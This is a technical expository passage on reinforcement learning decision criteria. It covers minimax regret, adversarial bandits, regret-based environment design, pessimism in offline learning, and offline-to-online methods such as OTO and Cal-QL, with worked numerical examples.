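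A different problem arises when the agent can't reach the benchmark, because minimax regret may then fail to distinguish between policies. Suppose the example of arms A and B has a third possible model, in which both arms yield 0.5 and one of two sealed boxes contains a prize worth 2,000. The agent may open only one box and has no clue which to choose. Choosing by coin flip gives an expected regret of 1,000 wherever the prize is, and no policy can guarantee less. If the agent flips a coin for the boxes, always playing A and trying B 20 times both have a largest regret of 1,000, so minimax regret ranks them equally, even though their largest regrets in the other two models are 400 and 8 respectively.

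One remedy is to compare each policy with the best policy that has only the agent's information, so that no policy gets credit for guessing the right box. Another is to break the tie by comparing regret in the remaining models. Either remedy restores the preference for trying B here, but the designer has to recognise that part of the regret is unavoidable.

Minimax regret also ignores how likely each model is. In the early 1950s, Savage imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Accepting the bet might lose the stake and refusing it might forgo an equal gain, so flipping a coin minimises the worst-case regret, although hardly anyone would have thought the bet worth taking. A person who can give rough probabilities can instead minimise the largest average regret over a credal set, and would refuse the bet if they put the chance of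 obsolescence at 5% or less.

Savage thought minimax regret was most acceptable when the largest regret it allows is small, which often happens because making observations sacrifices little compared with what depends on them. The example with arms A and B fits this description. An agent that couldn't learn would have a largest regret of at least 200, while one that drops B after a few failures would have a largest regret of 1.5. But by 1971 Savage had come to favour personal probabilities, and his new preface to the book listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

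### Regret in hindsight

All these regrets compare the agent with the best it could do in the true model. Adversarial bandits have no stable model, because an opponent sets the rewards in each round and may take into account the whole history, though not the agent's current choice. Regret is then usually defined as the total reward of the best fixed arm, under the rewards the opponent actually set, minus the agent's total.

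No deterministic rule can keep this regret low. Suppose there are two arms, and an opponent who knows the rule gives a reward of 0 to the arm the agent is about to pick and 1 to the other. Over T rounds, the agent earns nothing, while the two arms' rewards add up to T. At least one arm's rewards must total T/2 or more, so the agent's regret is at least T/2. UCB is deterministic apart from ties, so it fails against such an opponent.

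The standard algorithm for this problem, Exp3, randomises its choices. It treats 1 minus the reward as a loss and keeps a running estimate of each arm's total loss. After each round, it divides the observed loss by the probability with which it had chosen that arm and adds the result to the arm's estimate, leaving the other estimates unchanged. If an arm with a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 0.5, Exp3 adds 2 when it picks the arm and 0 otherwise, which averages to the actual loss of 0.5. In the next round, it picks each arm with a probability proportional to e^(−η × estimated total loss), where η sets how quickly it reacts.

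With a suitable η, the expected regret of Exp3 over T rounds with K arms is at most √(2KT·ln K), which is about 167 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. Kosoy notes that the best achievable rate is √(KT), the same as for arms with fixed averages. An agent can therefore learn almost as fast against an opponent as in an ordinary bandit, although it learns to match a weaker benchmark.

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and the other gives 1 in even rounds. Either arm alone earns half the possible reward, so an agent that also earns half has no regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight. This benchmark also doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted to different choices. Suppose arm C gives no reward itself but adds 0.5 to both arms' rewards in the next round, while arm D gives 0.1. An agent that always plays D earns 0.1 per round and has no regret, because C would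 have given nothing in any of those rounds. Always playing C would have earned about 0.5 per round.

### Choosing training environments

Reinforcement learning researchers also use these criteria to decide what an agent should practise on. A developer who wants an agent to find its way through mazes can generate them at random, but random walls rarely form a difficult maze. The developer could instead train a second program, called an adversary, to design mazes that give the agent as little reward as possible. This is maximin training, and it tends to produce mazes with no route to the goal. These mazes are the best result for the adversary because the agent earns no reward in them, but they don't teach the agent anything.

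*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of the problem with maximin, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case reward. One policy earns 0 in both of two environments, while another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects the policy that never succeeds, since its worst reward is 0 rather than −1.

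Their method, PAIRED, trains the adversary to maximise regret. Regret depends on the best possible score in a maze, which is usually unknown, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. Both agents attempt each maze several times, and the adversary's reward is

best score of the antagonist − average score of the main agent.

If a maze has no solution, both agents score zero and so does the adversary. The adversary scores well only by designing mazes that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't. Because faster solutions score higher, the adversary does best with the easiest such maze, and it has to design harder ones as the main agent improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that the main agent follows a minimax-regret policy if all three reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly make the best reply to the main agent. Training may not reach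 this equilibrium.

The tests on unfamiliar mazes used five training runs per method and ten attempts per run. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, agents trained with a reward-minimising adversary in 10%, and agents with random training in none. In another hard maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups in none. The reward-minimising adversary also failed with a simulated hopping robot. Once it could push the robot's joints at full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

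Regret-based training may also help with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to that corner instead of finding the cheese.

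Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in the other 1%, and total reward lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward, so training that gets within 0.01 of the highest average may produce such a mouse. It would fail in most mazes if the cheese were usually elsewhere. A regret-maximising adversary would keep choosing mazes with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learned to look for it.

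Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general guarantee for policies whose largest regret is within ε of the lowest possible. If the agent sees the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible largest regret is zero and a policy within ε of it loses at most ε in any mixture of mazes. If the agent sees only part of the maze, the guarantee must allow for unavoidable regret, as in the example with the boxes. The proof also assumes that training can include the rare mazes and that the reward signal is correct in them.

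The experiments compared random training with two regret-based methods in three simulated tasks. Both methods store the mazes on which the agent's estimated regret is highest and train on them repeatedly. One, ACCEL, also randomly changes stored mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training mazes that separated the true goal from the false one from 0.001% to 10%.

With random training, the mouse kept going to the corner until the share reached about 10%. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. In the corner task, every regret-based method trained the mouse to go for the cheese with a share of only 1%. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible score did best, working in all three tasks at every positive share tested.

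That calculation is rarely possible outside simple tasks. A more practical estimate uses the highest score the agent has achieved in a maze. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random training in the third task, where the mouse collected keys to open chests. Chests were plentiful in most training mazes, so hoarding keys usually worked. In the rare mazes with few chests, the mouse seldom achieved a high score by chance. Its highest score therefore understated what was possible, so the estimated regret was small and ACCEL didn't give those mazes extra practice.

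## Why pessimism helps when the data are fixed

The case for exploring assumes that the agent can collect more data and act on them. In offline learning, the agent must choose a policy using only a fixed dataset. The data come from a logging policy, such as the choices doctors made for the patients in a hospital's records. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, suggest using offline learning for clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education. It is hard to build accurate simulations of people for an agent to practise on, and trial and error on real people can harm them.

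Suppose a dataset covers 101 arms whose rewards are all 0 or 1. Arm S has 100 trials and averages 0.5, which is also its true average. The other 100 arms have one trial each and a true average of 0.3. About 30 of them will have given a reward of 1 on their only trial, and the chance that none did is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. An agent that picks the arm with the highest observed average will almost certainly pick one of these, and its average reward will be 0.3 per round rather than the observed 1.

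The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule picks S because its interval has the highest lower end. For all 101 intervals to contain their arms' true means at once with 95% probability, the half-width has to be about 0.2 for S and 2 for an arm with one trial. The lower end is then 0.3 for S and 0 for every other arm after clipping.

Each observed average is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, because overestimates are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. More data may not fix the problem if the logging policy still rarely picks some arms. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 samples, there is a bandit problem in which over 90% of the data come from the best arm, yet picking the arm with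 the highest average gives an expected reward almost 0.3 below the best arm's.

### Where the error comes from

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) split an offline agent's loss into three parts. In a bandit problem, the loss is the best arm's true average minus the chosen arm's. The table shows the three parts for the example, using the lower end of each interval as LCB's estimate.

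| Part of the loss | Picking the highest average | LCB |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation: the chosen arm's estimate minus its true average | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty: the best arm's true average minus its estimate | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Optimisation error: the best arm's estimate minus the chosen arm's | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.2 | 0 |

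Optimisation error is never positive if the agent picks the arm with the highest estimate. Intrinsic uncertainty involves only the best arm, whose identity does not depend on the data, so it averages to zero when the estimates are unbiased. Spurious correlation does not average to zero, because a lucky reward raises an arm's estimate and makes the agent more likely to choose that arm.

Pessimism removes the spurious correlation. If every interval contains the true average, the lower end of the chosen arm's interval can't exceed that arm's true average, so the first part of the loss is at most zero. The second part is at most 2w, where w is the half-width of the best arm's interval. The total loss is therefore at most 2w, however little data there is on the other arms. If S had 10,000 trials, this limit would be about 0.04.

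The proof for UCB also gave a limit of 2w, but in that proof w belonged to the arm the agent chose. This limit is useful online because each pull of the chosen arm narrows its interval. Offline, the data are fixed, so the interval never narrows, and an optimistic agent may commit to an arm that was tried only once.

### Pessimistic value iteration

In a Markov decision process, these errors add up over the steps of an episode. Spurious correlation is the sum of the errors along the learned policy's path, and intrinsic uncertainty is the sum along the best policy's path. Spurious correlation is harder to avoid than in a bandit because a dataset rarely contains many visits to every state and action.

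Jin and colleagues proposed pessimistic value iteration, which works like UCB-VI but subtracts a penalty from the value of each action instead of adding a bonus, and keeps values from falling below 0. In a problem with few enough states to list, the penalty can be the same size as UCB-VI's simplest bonus, about H/√n, where n is now the number of visits in the dataset. A penalty in a late state also lowers the value of every earlier action that leads there, so the resulting policy avoids heading towards poorly recorded states even when the first steps towards them are well recorded.

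With high probability, the loss is at most

2 × (the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path).

Suppose H is 10, each step gives a reward of at most 1, and the data contain every step of the best path a million times. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each penalty is 10/1,000, or 0.01, and the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible total reward of 10. This bound holds even if the data include nothing from the rest of the environment.

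The theorem assumes only that the data come from the same process the agent will face. Whoever collected them may have chosen actions in any way, including in response to earlier results. If the data omit a step of the best path, the penalty there is so large that the bound guarantees little. But the same argument works when comparing the agent with any other policy, so the agent still does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

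Jin and colleagues also show that some of this loss is unavoidable. In linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on known features, no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

### Coverage of one policy or of all

Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the states a policy would reach and the actions it would take there. For each state-action pair, we can divide the share of time that a policy π spends on it by its share of the data. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient, C(π). A value of 1 means the data match what π would do, and higher values mean worse coverage. In the opening example, S has 100 of the 200 trials, so the policy of always pulling S has a coefficient of 2. Each of the other arms has one trial, so a policy of always pulling one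 of them has a coefficient of 200.

Older guarantees for offline learning required good coverage of every policy the agent might choose. Jiang and Xie give an example in which no dataset can provide this. Suppose each action leads to a new branch of a tree. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and at least one of them makes up less than a millionth of the data. Single-policy coverage requires a low coefficient only for the policy the agent is trying to match. If the logging policy always took the best path, that coefficient would be 1.

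The coefficient compares single steps, not whole episodes, which makes a large difference in long tasks. Suppose a task has one state, and the logging policy chooses between two actions by coin flip for 20 steps. Only about one recorded episode in a million matches the policy of always taking the first action, but half of the recorded steps do. The coefficient is therefore 2, and a moderate amount of data is enough to evaluate the policy, whereas a method that reweights complete episodes would need an enormous dataset.

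Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, under single-policy coverage, LCB loses at most about √(C/N) in a bandit problem with N samples, where C is the coefficient of the best arm and logarithmic factors are ignored. When C is 2 or more, no algorithm has a better worst case.

When C is below 2, the best arm supplies over half of the data, and picking the most common arm works better than LCB. If the best arm supplies 80% of 100 samples on average, the chance that it isn't the most common is below one in a billion, while LCB's guarantee is only about 0.11. But picking the most common arm can fail completely once C exceeds 2, and no setting of LCB's penalty is optimal both below and above 2. This drawback disappears in contextual bandits, where the agent sees which of several situations it is in before choosing. There, LCB has the best possible worst case at every level of coverage, up to logarithmic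 factors.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, replace the single worst ratio with a sum over the states the best policy visits, so a badly covered state matters only as much as that policy visits it. They also base the penalty on how much the next reward and value vary, as UCB-VI's better bonus does. With 10 steps per episode, this cuts the number of episodes the worst-case guarantee requires by a factor of about 10. If the environment is deterministic and the data cover everything, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded episodes.

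### How pessimistic to be

Subtracting a separate penalty at every step can be too cautious, since it treats every estimate as too high at once. Suppose a policy takes two steps, with a reward of θ for the first and 1 − θ for the second, and the data show only that θ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Each reward could be as low as 0.3, so separate penalties value the policy at 0.6. But the rewards can't both be 0.3, because they always add up to 1.

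Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this mistake. For each policy, their method works as follows.

1. Start with a set of candidate value functions, each of which assigns a value to every action in every state.
2. Keep the functions that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, meaning that the value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows.
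3. Take the lowest value that any remaining function gives the policy at the starting state.

The agent then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. This is a maximin choice, but over a set that shrinks as data accumulate, so the method becomes less cautious over time, as LCB does. In a linear problem with d features and few actions, it needs about 1/d as many samples as the earlier guarantee for pessimistic value iteration required.

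The basic method is hard to compute because it has to search through every policy. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version that is efficient when the value functions are linear. According to Jiang and Xie, the search for the lowest consistent value is hard to tune with neural networks, so practical versions estimate values in a more standard way that breaks the theoretical guarantee.

Another approach is to be pessimistic about how much a new policy improves on a baseline, usually the policy already in use. Suppose the data are consistent with two models.

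| Policy | Reward in model 1 | Reward in model 2 | Worst reward | Worst change from the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Revised | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 | +0.05 |

Ordinary pessimism picks the cautious policy, which would be much worse than the current one if model 1 were true. Relative pessimism picks the revised policy, which is better than the current one in both models. Like minimax regret, it is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers the reward of every policy equally. It also can't pick a policy worse than the baseline in the true model, as long as the true model is in the set, because the baseline always scores 0. Sentenac and colleagues trace this idea to two 2022 papers, one by Xie and others and one by Cheng and others.

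The basic guarantees for pessimism date from December 2020 to October 2021, and the 2025 survey by Jiang and Xie still organises the theory around them. The survey also relaxes the technical condition that applying the Bellman equation to a candidate value function gives another candidate, requiring it only for the policy the agent is trying to match. For all other policies, it is enough that the candidates include the policy's true value function, which is a weaker requirement.

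Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct the least pessimistic estimate of a policy's reward for which the probability of overestimation falls at least as fast as a chosen rate as the data grow. Their method works with a single unbroken record from an unknown logging policy, whereas most of the earlier theory treats the samples or episodes as independent. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, and the running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. The algorithm still performed well on standard test problems.

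### Is pessimism the best rule offline?

The opening example favours LCB partly because the rarely tried arms are bad. If their true average were 0.7 instead of 0.3, LCB would still pick S and earn 0.5, while UCB and the highest-average rule would both earn 0.7.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show how general this problem is. They study rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

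average reward + α/√n,

where n is the arm's number of trials. A negative α gives LCB, a positive α gives UCB and zero gives the highest-average rule. All of these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided that α is not too large in either direction. If the number of trials of each arm is fixed and the true averages can be anything, the largest possible loss depends mainly on the arm with the fewest trials. No rule can tell from one trial whether that arm is the best or the worst, so each rule has some problem on which it does badly.

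LCB and UCB do differ on particular problems. LCB does well if at least one good arm has many trials, while UCB does well if every arm worse than some good arm has many trials, so that it can rule them out. UCB's condition is harder to meet when there are many arms. Suppose 5 of 10 arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one trial each. Then LCB has a better guarantee than UCB with probability at least 251/252. With two arms, each rule has the better guarantee about half the time. Simulations of the actual losses showed the same pattern.

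Xiao and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. A rule that favours one arm does extremely well when that arm is better, and favouring it slightly barely affects the rule's worst case. So for any algorithm, there is a problem on which another rule that favours the better arm does far better. Yin and Wang do prove a lower bound for individual problems, but they compare each problem with a similar one that the data can hardly distinguish from it, so a rule gains nothing from happening to favour the better arm in one of them.

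LCB does win under a criterion that accounts for difficulty. Xiao and colleagues divide the loss on each problem by the error in estimating the best arm's average when it is already known which arm is best. LCB is nearly optimal by this measure, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. If S is the best arm, its 100 trials give its average to within about 0.05, so a rule must have a small loss to score well, whereas a large loss is acceptable if the best arm has only one trial. This describes when LCB works well but doesn't independently show that LCB is right, since the criterion allows large losses on the problems where LCB fails. Xiao and colleagues present the result only as a characterisation of pessimism.

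This is consistent with the optimality result of Rashidinejad and colleagues, which, as Sentenac and colleagues explain, fixes the coverage coefficient of the best arm. Setting it at 2, for example, means the best arm supplies at least half of the data, which excludes every problem in which the logging policy neglected that arm. Xiao and colleagues allow such problems. The case for pessimism therefore depends on believing that the logging policy did not neglect the best arm. That is reasonable if experienced doctors chose the treatments, but not if the logging policy avoided the best treatment because it was new or expensive.

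Comparing LCB with the logging policy gives an argument for LCB that doesn't need this belief. LCB's average reward falls short of any given arm's by at most the width of that arm's interval. The logging policy's average reward is a weighted average over the arms, and the arms with wide intervals have small weights because the policy rarely chose them. With 10 arms and 10,000 samples, it follows that LCB earns at most about 0.11 less per round than the logging policy, however the samples are divided and whatever the true averages are. UCB has no such guarantee, because it might pick an arm with one trial and a true average of 0. An organisation replacing a working policy may care more about this protection than about the chance of finding a neglected better arm, unless it can keep collecting data afterwards.

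### Learning from the wrong rewards

Experiments suggest that pessimism sometimes succeeds for a reason largely unrelated to estimating rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on standard offline datasets. In many runs, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and the agents often still learned good policies. On some data from a simulated hopping robot, whose task is to move forward quickly without falling, agents trained on false rewards did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and occasionally better than agents trained on the true rewards.

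The explanation is pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A pessimistic algorithm gives low values to whatever the data don't cover, so it favours policies that can stay within the data for a long time. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct". The hopping robot's episodes end when it falls, so its long episodes are mostly good ones. When training on false rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the final step of each episode that ended in a fall. Falling then led to situations the data didn't cover, and the agents learned to stay upright without being rewarded for it.

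The same effect appears in a small grid world where the true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recorded episodes end early if the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration learned to reach the key with all three kinds of false reward. With negated rewards, touching lava gives +1, but the recorded episode ends there and the algorithm assumes the worst about what follows. An agent that imitated the recorded actions failed because it copied the bad episodes as well as the good ones.

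The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. In the datasets for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, every episode lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs. Agents trained there with false rewards mostly did no better than the logging policy or an imitator. True rewards also helped more when the data came from several different policies, because an agent could then stay within the data and still behave well or badly. Among the algorithms, two provably pessimistic methods were the most reliable, while conservative Q-learning, a popular method, failed almost completely with false rewards on the data from a walking robot.

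High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm makes good use of rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on false rewards to measure how much of its score comes from the data alone. Their results fit the theory, which guarantees only that a pessimistic agent will do nearly as well as the policies its data cover. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the rewards make little difference to the agent's score.

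The same tendency can make an agent safer. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can remain in them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely leave them. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and training agents on the rest with ordinary offline algorithms. The agents performed about as well as the best specialised safety methods and mostly avoided unsafe states, except in tasks that involved moving in a circle, where the specialised methods also struggled.

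More varied data improve the best policy an agent could learn from correct rewards, but they also give the agent more ways to go wrong when the rewards are false. And if the data are biased against the behaviour the designer wants, a pessimistic agent may learn the wrong behaviour even from correct rewards.

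## Moving from pessimistic offline training to optimistic online learning

Many agents start with a fixed dataset and then act, which researchers call offline-to-online learning. For example, a company that replaces its recommendation system has records from the old system and will collect more once the new one is running. The case for pessimism is strongest at the start, and the case for optimism grows as more rounds follow, so the agent has to decide when to switch.

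Sentenac and colleagues study this problem for bandits. If the dataset covers every arm well except one, UCB pulls that arm even when only one round remains, while LCB may never try it, however many rounds remain. Which fault loses more reward depends on the horizon (the number of rounds the agent will play), which the agent may not know.

### Two benchmarks

Worst-case regret against the best arm does not reveal UCB's fault, because UCB's worst case is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest any algorithm can achieve. This is true at every horizon, as it is in the purely offline case.

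Sentenac and colleagues therefore also measure regret against the logging policy. If m_i of the m samples come from arm i, the logging policy's average reward is

μ_log = Σ (m_i / m) · μ(i).

The agent's regret against the old policy over T rounds is T·μ_log, where μ_log is the old policy's true average reward per round, minus the sum of the true average rewards of the arms the agent pulls. This regret is negative if the agent improves on the old policy.

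The table applies their worst-case results to a dataset of 10,000 samples from 10 arms, with 9,100 from one arm and 100 from each of the other nine. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparison. The figures for the logging policy are upper limits.

| Rounds | UCB against best arm | LCB against best arm | UCB against logging policy | LCB against logging policy |
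|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 316 | 1,000 | 316 | 185 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 18,539 |

Over a single round, UCB and LCB perform equally well compared with the best arm, but LCB is much safer compared with the logging policy. When the horizon equals the size of the dataset, each rule is better on one benchmark. When the horizon is much longer than that, UCB is better on both. However, if every arm has the same number of samples, LCB has no advantage at any horizon.

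LCB's worst-case regret against the best arm grows in proportion to the horizon T. Sentenac and colleagues prove that if the least-sampled arm has n ≥ 5 offline samples, this regret is at least 0.15·T/√n. With n = 100, that is at least 15,000 over a million rounds. In their proof, the least-sampled arm is the best, and every other arm gives a constant reward. With a fixed probability, the best arm's samples are so low that LCB chooses another arm in the first round. Because that arm's reward is constant, its lower confidence bound never falls, and LCB keeps choosing it.

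### An exploration budget

Their algorithm, OTO, plays UCB when it can afford to and LCB otherwise. It uses two numbers computed from the dataset. The first, β, is the average width of the arms' confidence intervals, weighted by each arm's share of the data. If the intervals hold, LCB earns at most β less per round than the logging policy. The other is a safe benchmark,

γ = (lower end of LCB's first choice) − αβ,

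where α is a positive number that the designer chooses.

In each round, OTO finds the arm that UCB would pull and computes a budget by adding three amounts:

- for each past UCB round, the current lower end of the arm pulled, minus γ
- the lower end of UCB's present choice, minus γ
- αβ for each past LCB round and each round still to come after this one.

OTO pulls UCB's arm if the budget is positive and LCB's arm otherwise. The budget includes the αβ terms because OTO keeps the highest lower end it has computed for each arm. LCB's choice therefore always has a lower end at least αβ above γ, so every LCB round adds at least αβ to the budget. OTO can count these gains from future rounds in advance because it could always pull LCB's arm in those rounds.

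In the S-and-N example, where S has 100 trials and N has 4, β is about 0.313. With α = 0.2, each LCB round adds 0.063 to the budget, and γ is 0.302. Suppose the agent has 20 rounds and N continues to average 0.4. The lower end for N stays at 0 throughout, so each trial of N uses 0.302 of the budget and forgoes the 0.063 that an LCB round would have added.

| Round | Trials of N so far online | Budget | Choice |
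|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | N |
| 2 | 1 | 0.53 | N |
| 3 | 2 | 0.16 | N |
| 4 | 3 | −0.20 | S |
| 5 to 20 | 3 | −0.20 | S |

The budget stays at −0.20 after round 4 because it already included each LCB round before that round was played. If N had given a reward of 1 in all three trials, its lower confidence bound would have risen to 0.14. The budget in round 4 would have been 0.37, and the agent would have tried N again.

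With five rounds or fewer, OTO never tries N. With 100 rounds, its budget allows all 30 trials that UCB makes before returning to S. A larger α loosens the budget and makes OTO behave more like UCB, while α = 0 turns it into LCB.

If the horizon is unknown, OTO first assumes that it is 2 rounds and doubles it each time those rounds run out. Each doubling adds future rounds that can make up for possible losses from exploring, so the agent explores in bursts. With the same intervals as above, it tries N once in round 5, once in round 9 and three times from round 17.

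### What the algorithm guarantees

Sentenac and colleagues prove two limits that hold together with probability at least 1 − 2Tδ, after any number of rounds t up to T. Against the logging policy, OTO's regret is at most

t · (1 + α) · β,

or t·(1 + 2α)·β if the horizon is unknown. Against the best arm, it is at most

Σ D_i · max(0, 4·ln(K/δ)/D_i² − m_i) + 12K·ln(K/δ)/(αβ) + K,

where K is the number of arms and D_i is arm i's gap. The sum covers the arms that are worse than the best.

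LCB loses at most about tβ relative to the logging policy over t rounds, and OTO's bound is higher by only αβ per round. In the earlier example with 10 arms and 10,000 samples, LCB loses at most about 0.11 per round, and OTO with α = 0.2 loses at most about 0.13.

The sum in the second limit resembles UCB's regret, reduced by the information already in the dataset. An arm with enough offline samples adds nothing to it. The next term is the regret added by keeping to the budget, and it grows only logarithmically with the horizon. But it is over 30,000 in the same example, so the second guarantee means little until the agent has played far more rounds than that.

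The algorithm did much better than this in simulations. Sentenac and colleagues used 20 arms, with 200 offline samples for each of 10 arms and none for the others. When the sampled arms were the best, LCB beat UCB at horizons of both 200 and 2,000. When one unsampled arm was the best, LCB still did better at 200 rounds, but UCB did much better at 2,000. OTO began with UCB in all four cases, then switched to LCB in the three that favoured LCB and stayed with UCB in the fourth. When the horizon was unknown, OTO did worse in the fourth case because it kept returning to LCB while its assumed horizon was short.

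They also simulated an advertising company that had records from one ad-selection model and six new models to try. Each model was an arm, and a click gave a reward of 1. When one new model was better than the old one, LCB earned more over 3,000 rounds and UCB earned more over 300,000. OTO came close to the better of the two with α at 0.3 or 1. Choosing the model that best predicted clicks in held-out records from the old model consistently did worse than these methods. The old model had selected the ads in those records, so accuracy on them was a poor measure of how a new model would perform.

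Treating each arm separately is inefficient when there are many arms. In *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026) extend the budget to problems in which rewards depend linearly on known features, so one arm's rewards give information about the others. Their regret bounds grow with the number of features instead of the number of arms.

Their algorithm doesn't count on future rounds to make up for exploration, so it usually has to build up a budget with LCB before it can explore, whereas OTO with a known horizon explores first. In a test with 100 arms and 20 features, their algorithm stayed close to LCB over 1,000 rounds and came to match UCB over 8,000. Exploring early leaves more time to use a discovery, while building the budget first protects an agent that might be stopped without warning. Both algorithms assume that rewards have the same distributions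 online as in the dataset, which may not hold for a company whose customers change over time.

### Why performance drops when fine-tuning starts

In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks estimate the value of each action in each state. An agent trained pessimistically on a dataset often gets worse when it starts fine-tuning, the stage where it learns online, and sometimes it never recovers.

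*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traces one cause of the performance drop early in online training to conservative Q-learning (CQL), which pushes down the estimated values of actions outside the data. Suppose the trained policy's true value is 0.8 but its estimated value is 0.1. If the agent then tries a different action and earns 0.3, that action looks better than the policy, so the agent switches to it and performs worse. In the paper's experiments, performance recovered as the estimates rose to the scale of the true values.

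Cal-QL keeps the estimates pessimistic but stops them from falling too far. It uses a reference policy, normally the logging policy, whose value the designer can estimate by averaging recorded returns. CQL's penalty is

(average estimate for the learned policy's actions) − (average estimate for the recorded actions),

and training makes this penalty small. Cal-QL replaces each estimate in the first average with the reference policy's value whenever the estimate is lower, so training gains nothing by pushing it down further. If the logging policy is worth 0.5, the estimate for the trained policy should stay at or above about 0.5, and an action that earns 0.3 no longer looks attractive.

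Nakamoto and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting the regret of each episode into two parts:

(optimal value − highest estimate) + (highest estimate − true value of the agent's policy).

Pessimism keeps the second part small but can make the first large, and calibration limits the first. Calibration helps most when the dataset is narrow and comes from a good policy. With a broad dataset from a poor policy, CQL's estimates are usually above the reference value already, so CQL behaves about the same with or without calibration.

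The tests covered 11 tasks in which simulated robots crossed mazes, worked in a kitchen or handled objects. On a scale of 0 to 100, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 before fine-tuning to 90 after it, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. On a task where a robotic hand turned a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. These were leading results in 2023, and later methods have improved on them.

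A different problem arises when the agent discards the dataset before fine-tuning. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "downward spiral". Each update to an action's value relies on the estimated value of what the agent does next. Early in fine-tuning, that next step is often unfamiliar, and pessimistic training has given it a very low value. The update spreads this low value to the action just taken, and later updates spread it further. In one kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL recovered but barely improved on its starting performance.

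### Mixing old and new data

Keeping the dataset prevents much of this damage, but the agent then has to decide how much to train on old data. If it puts all its experience in one pool and the dataset is large, it may rarely train on new observations. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) presents a method that trains a network to estimate how closely each old observation resembles the agent's new experience, then reuses the most similar ones more often. The method also trains several pessimistic value estimates instead of one.

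Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that a simpler mixture could work without offline training. Their method, RLPD, starts with a randomly initialised agent and takes half of each training batch from the old data and half from the new. The main danger is then that the network can greatly overestimate the value of actions it has never seen.

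RLPD limits its value estimates with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the size of the last layer's weights bounds every estimate. Unlike a pessimistic penalty, this doesn't discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar actions. RLPD also trains ten value networks and makes many updates per step, so the agent learns more from each observation.

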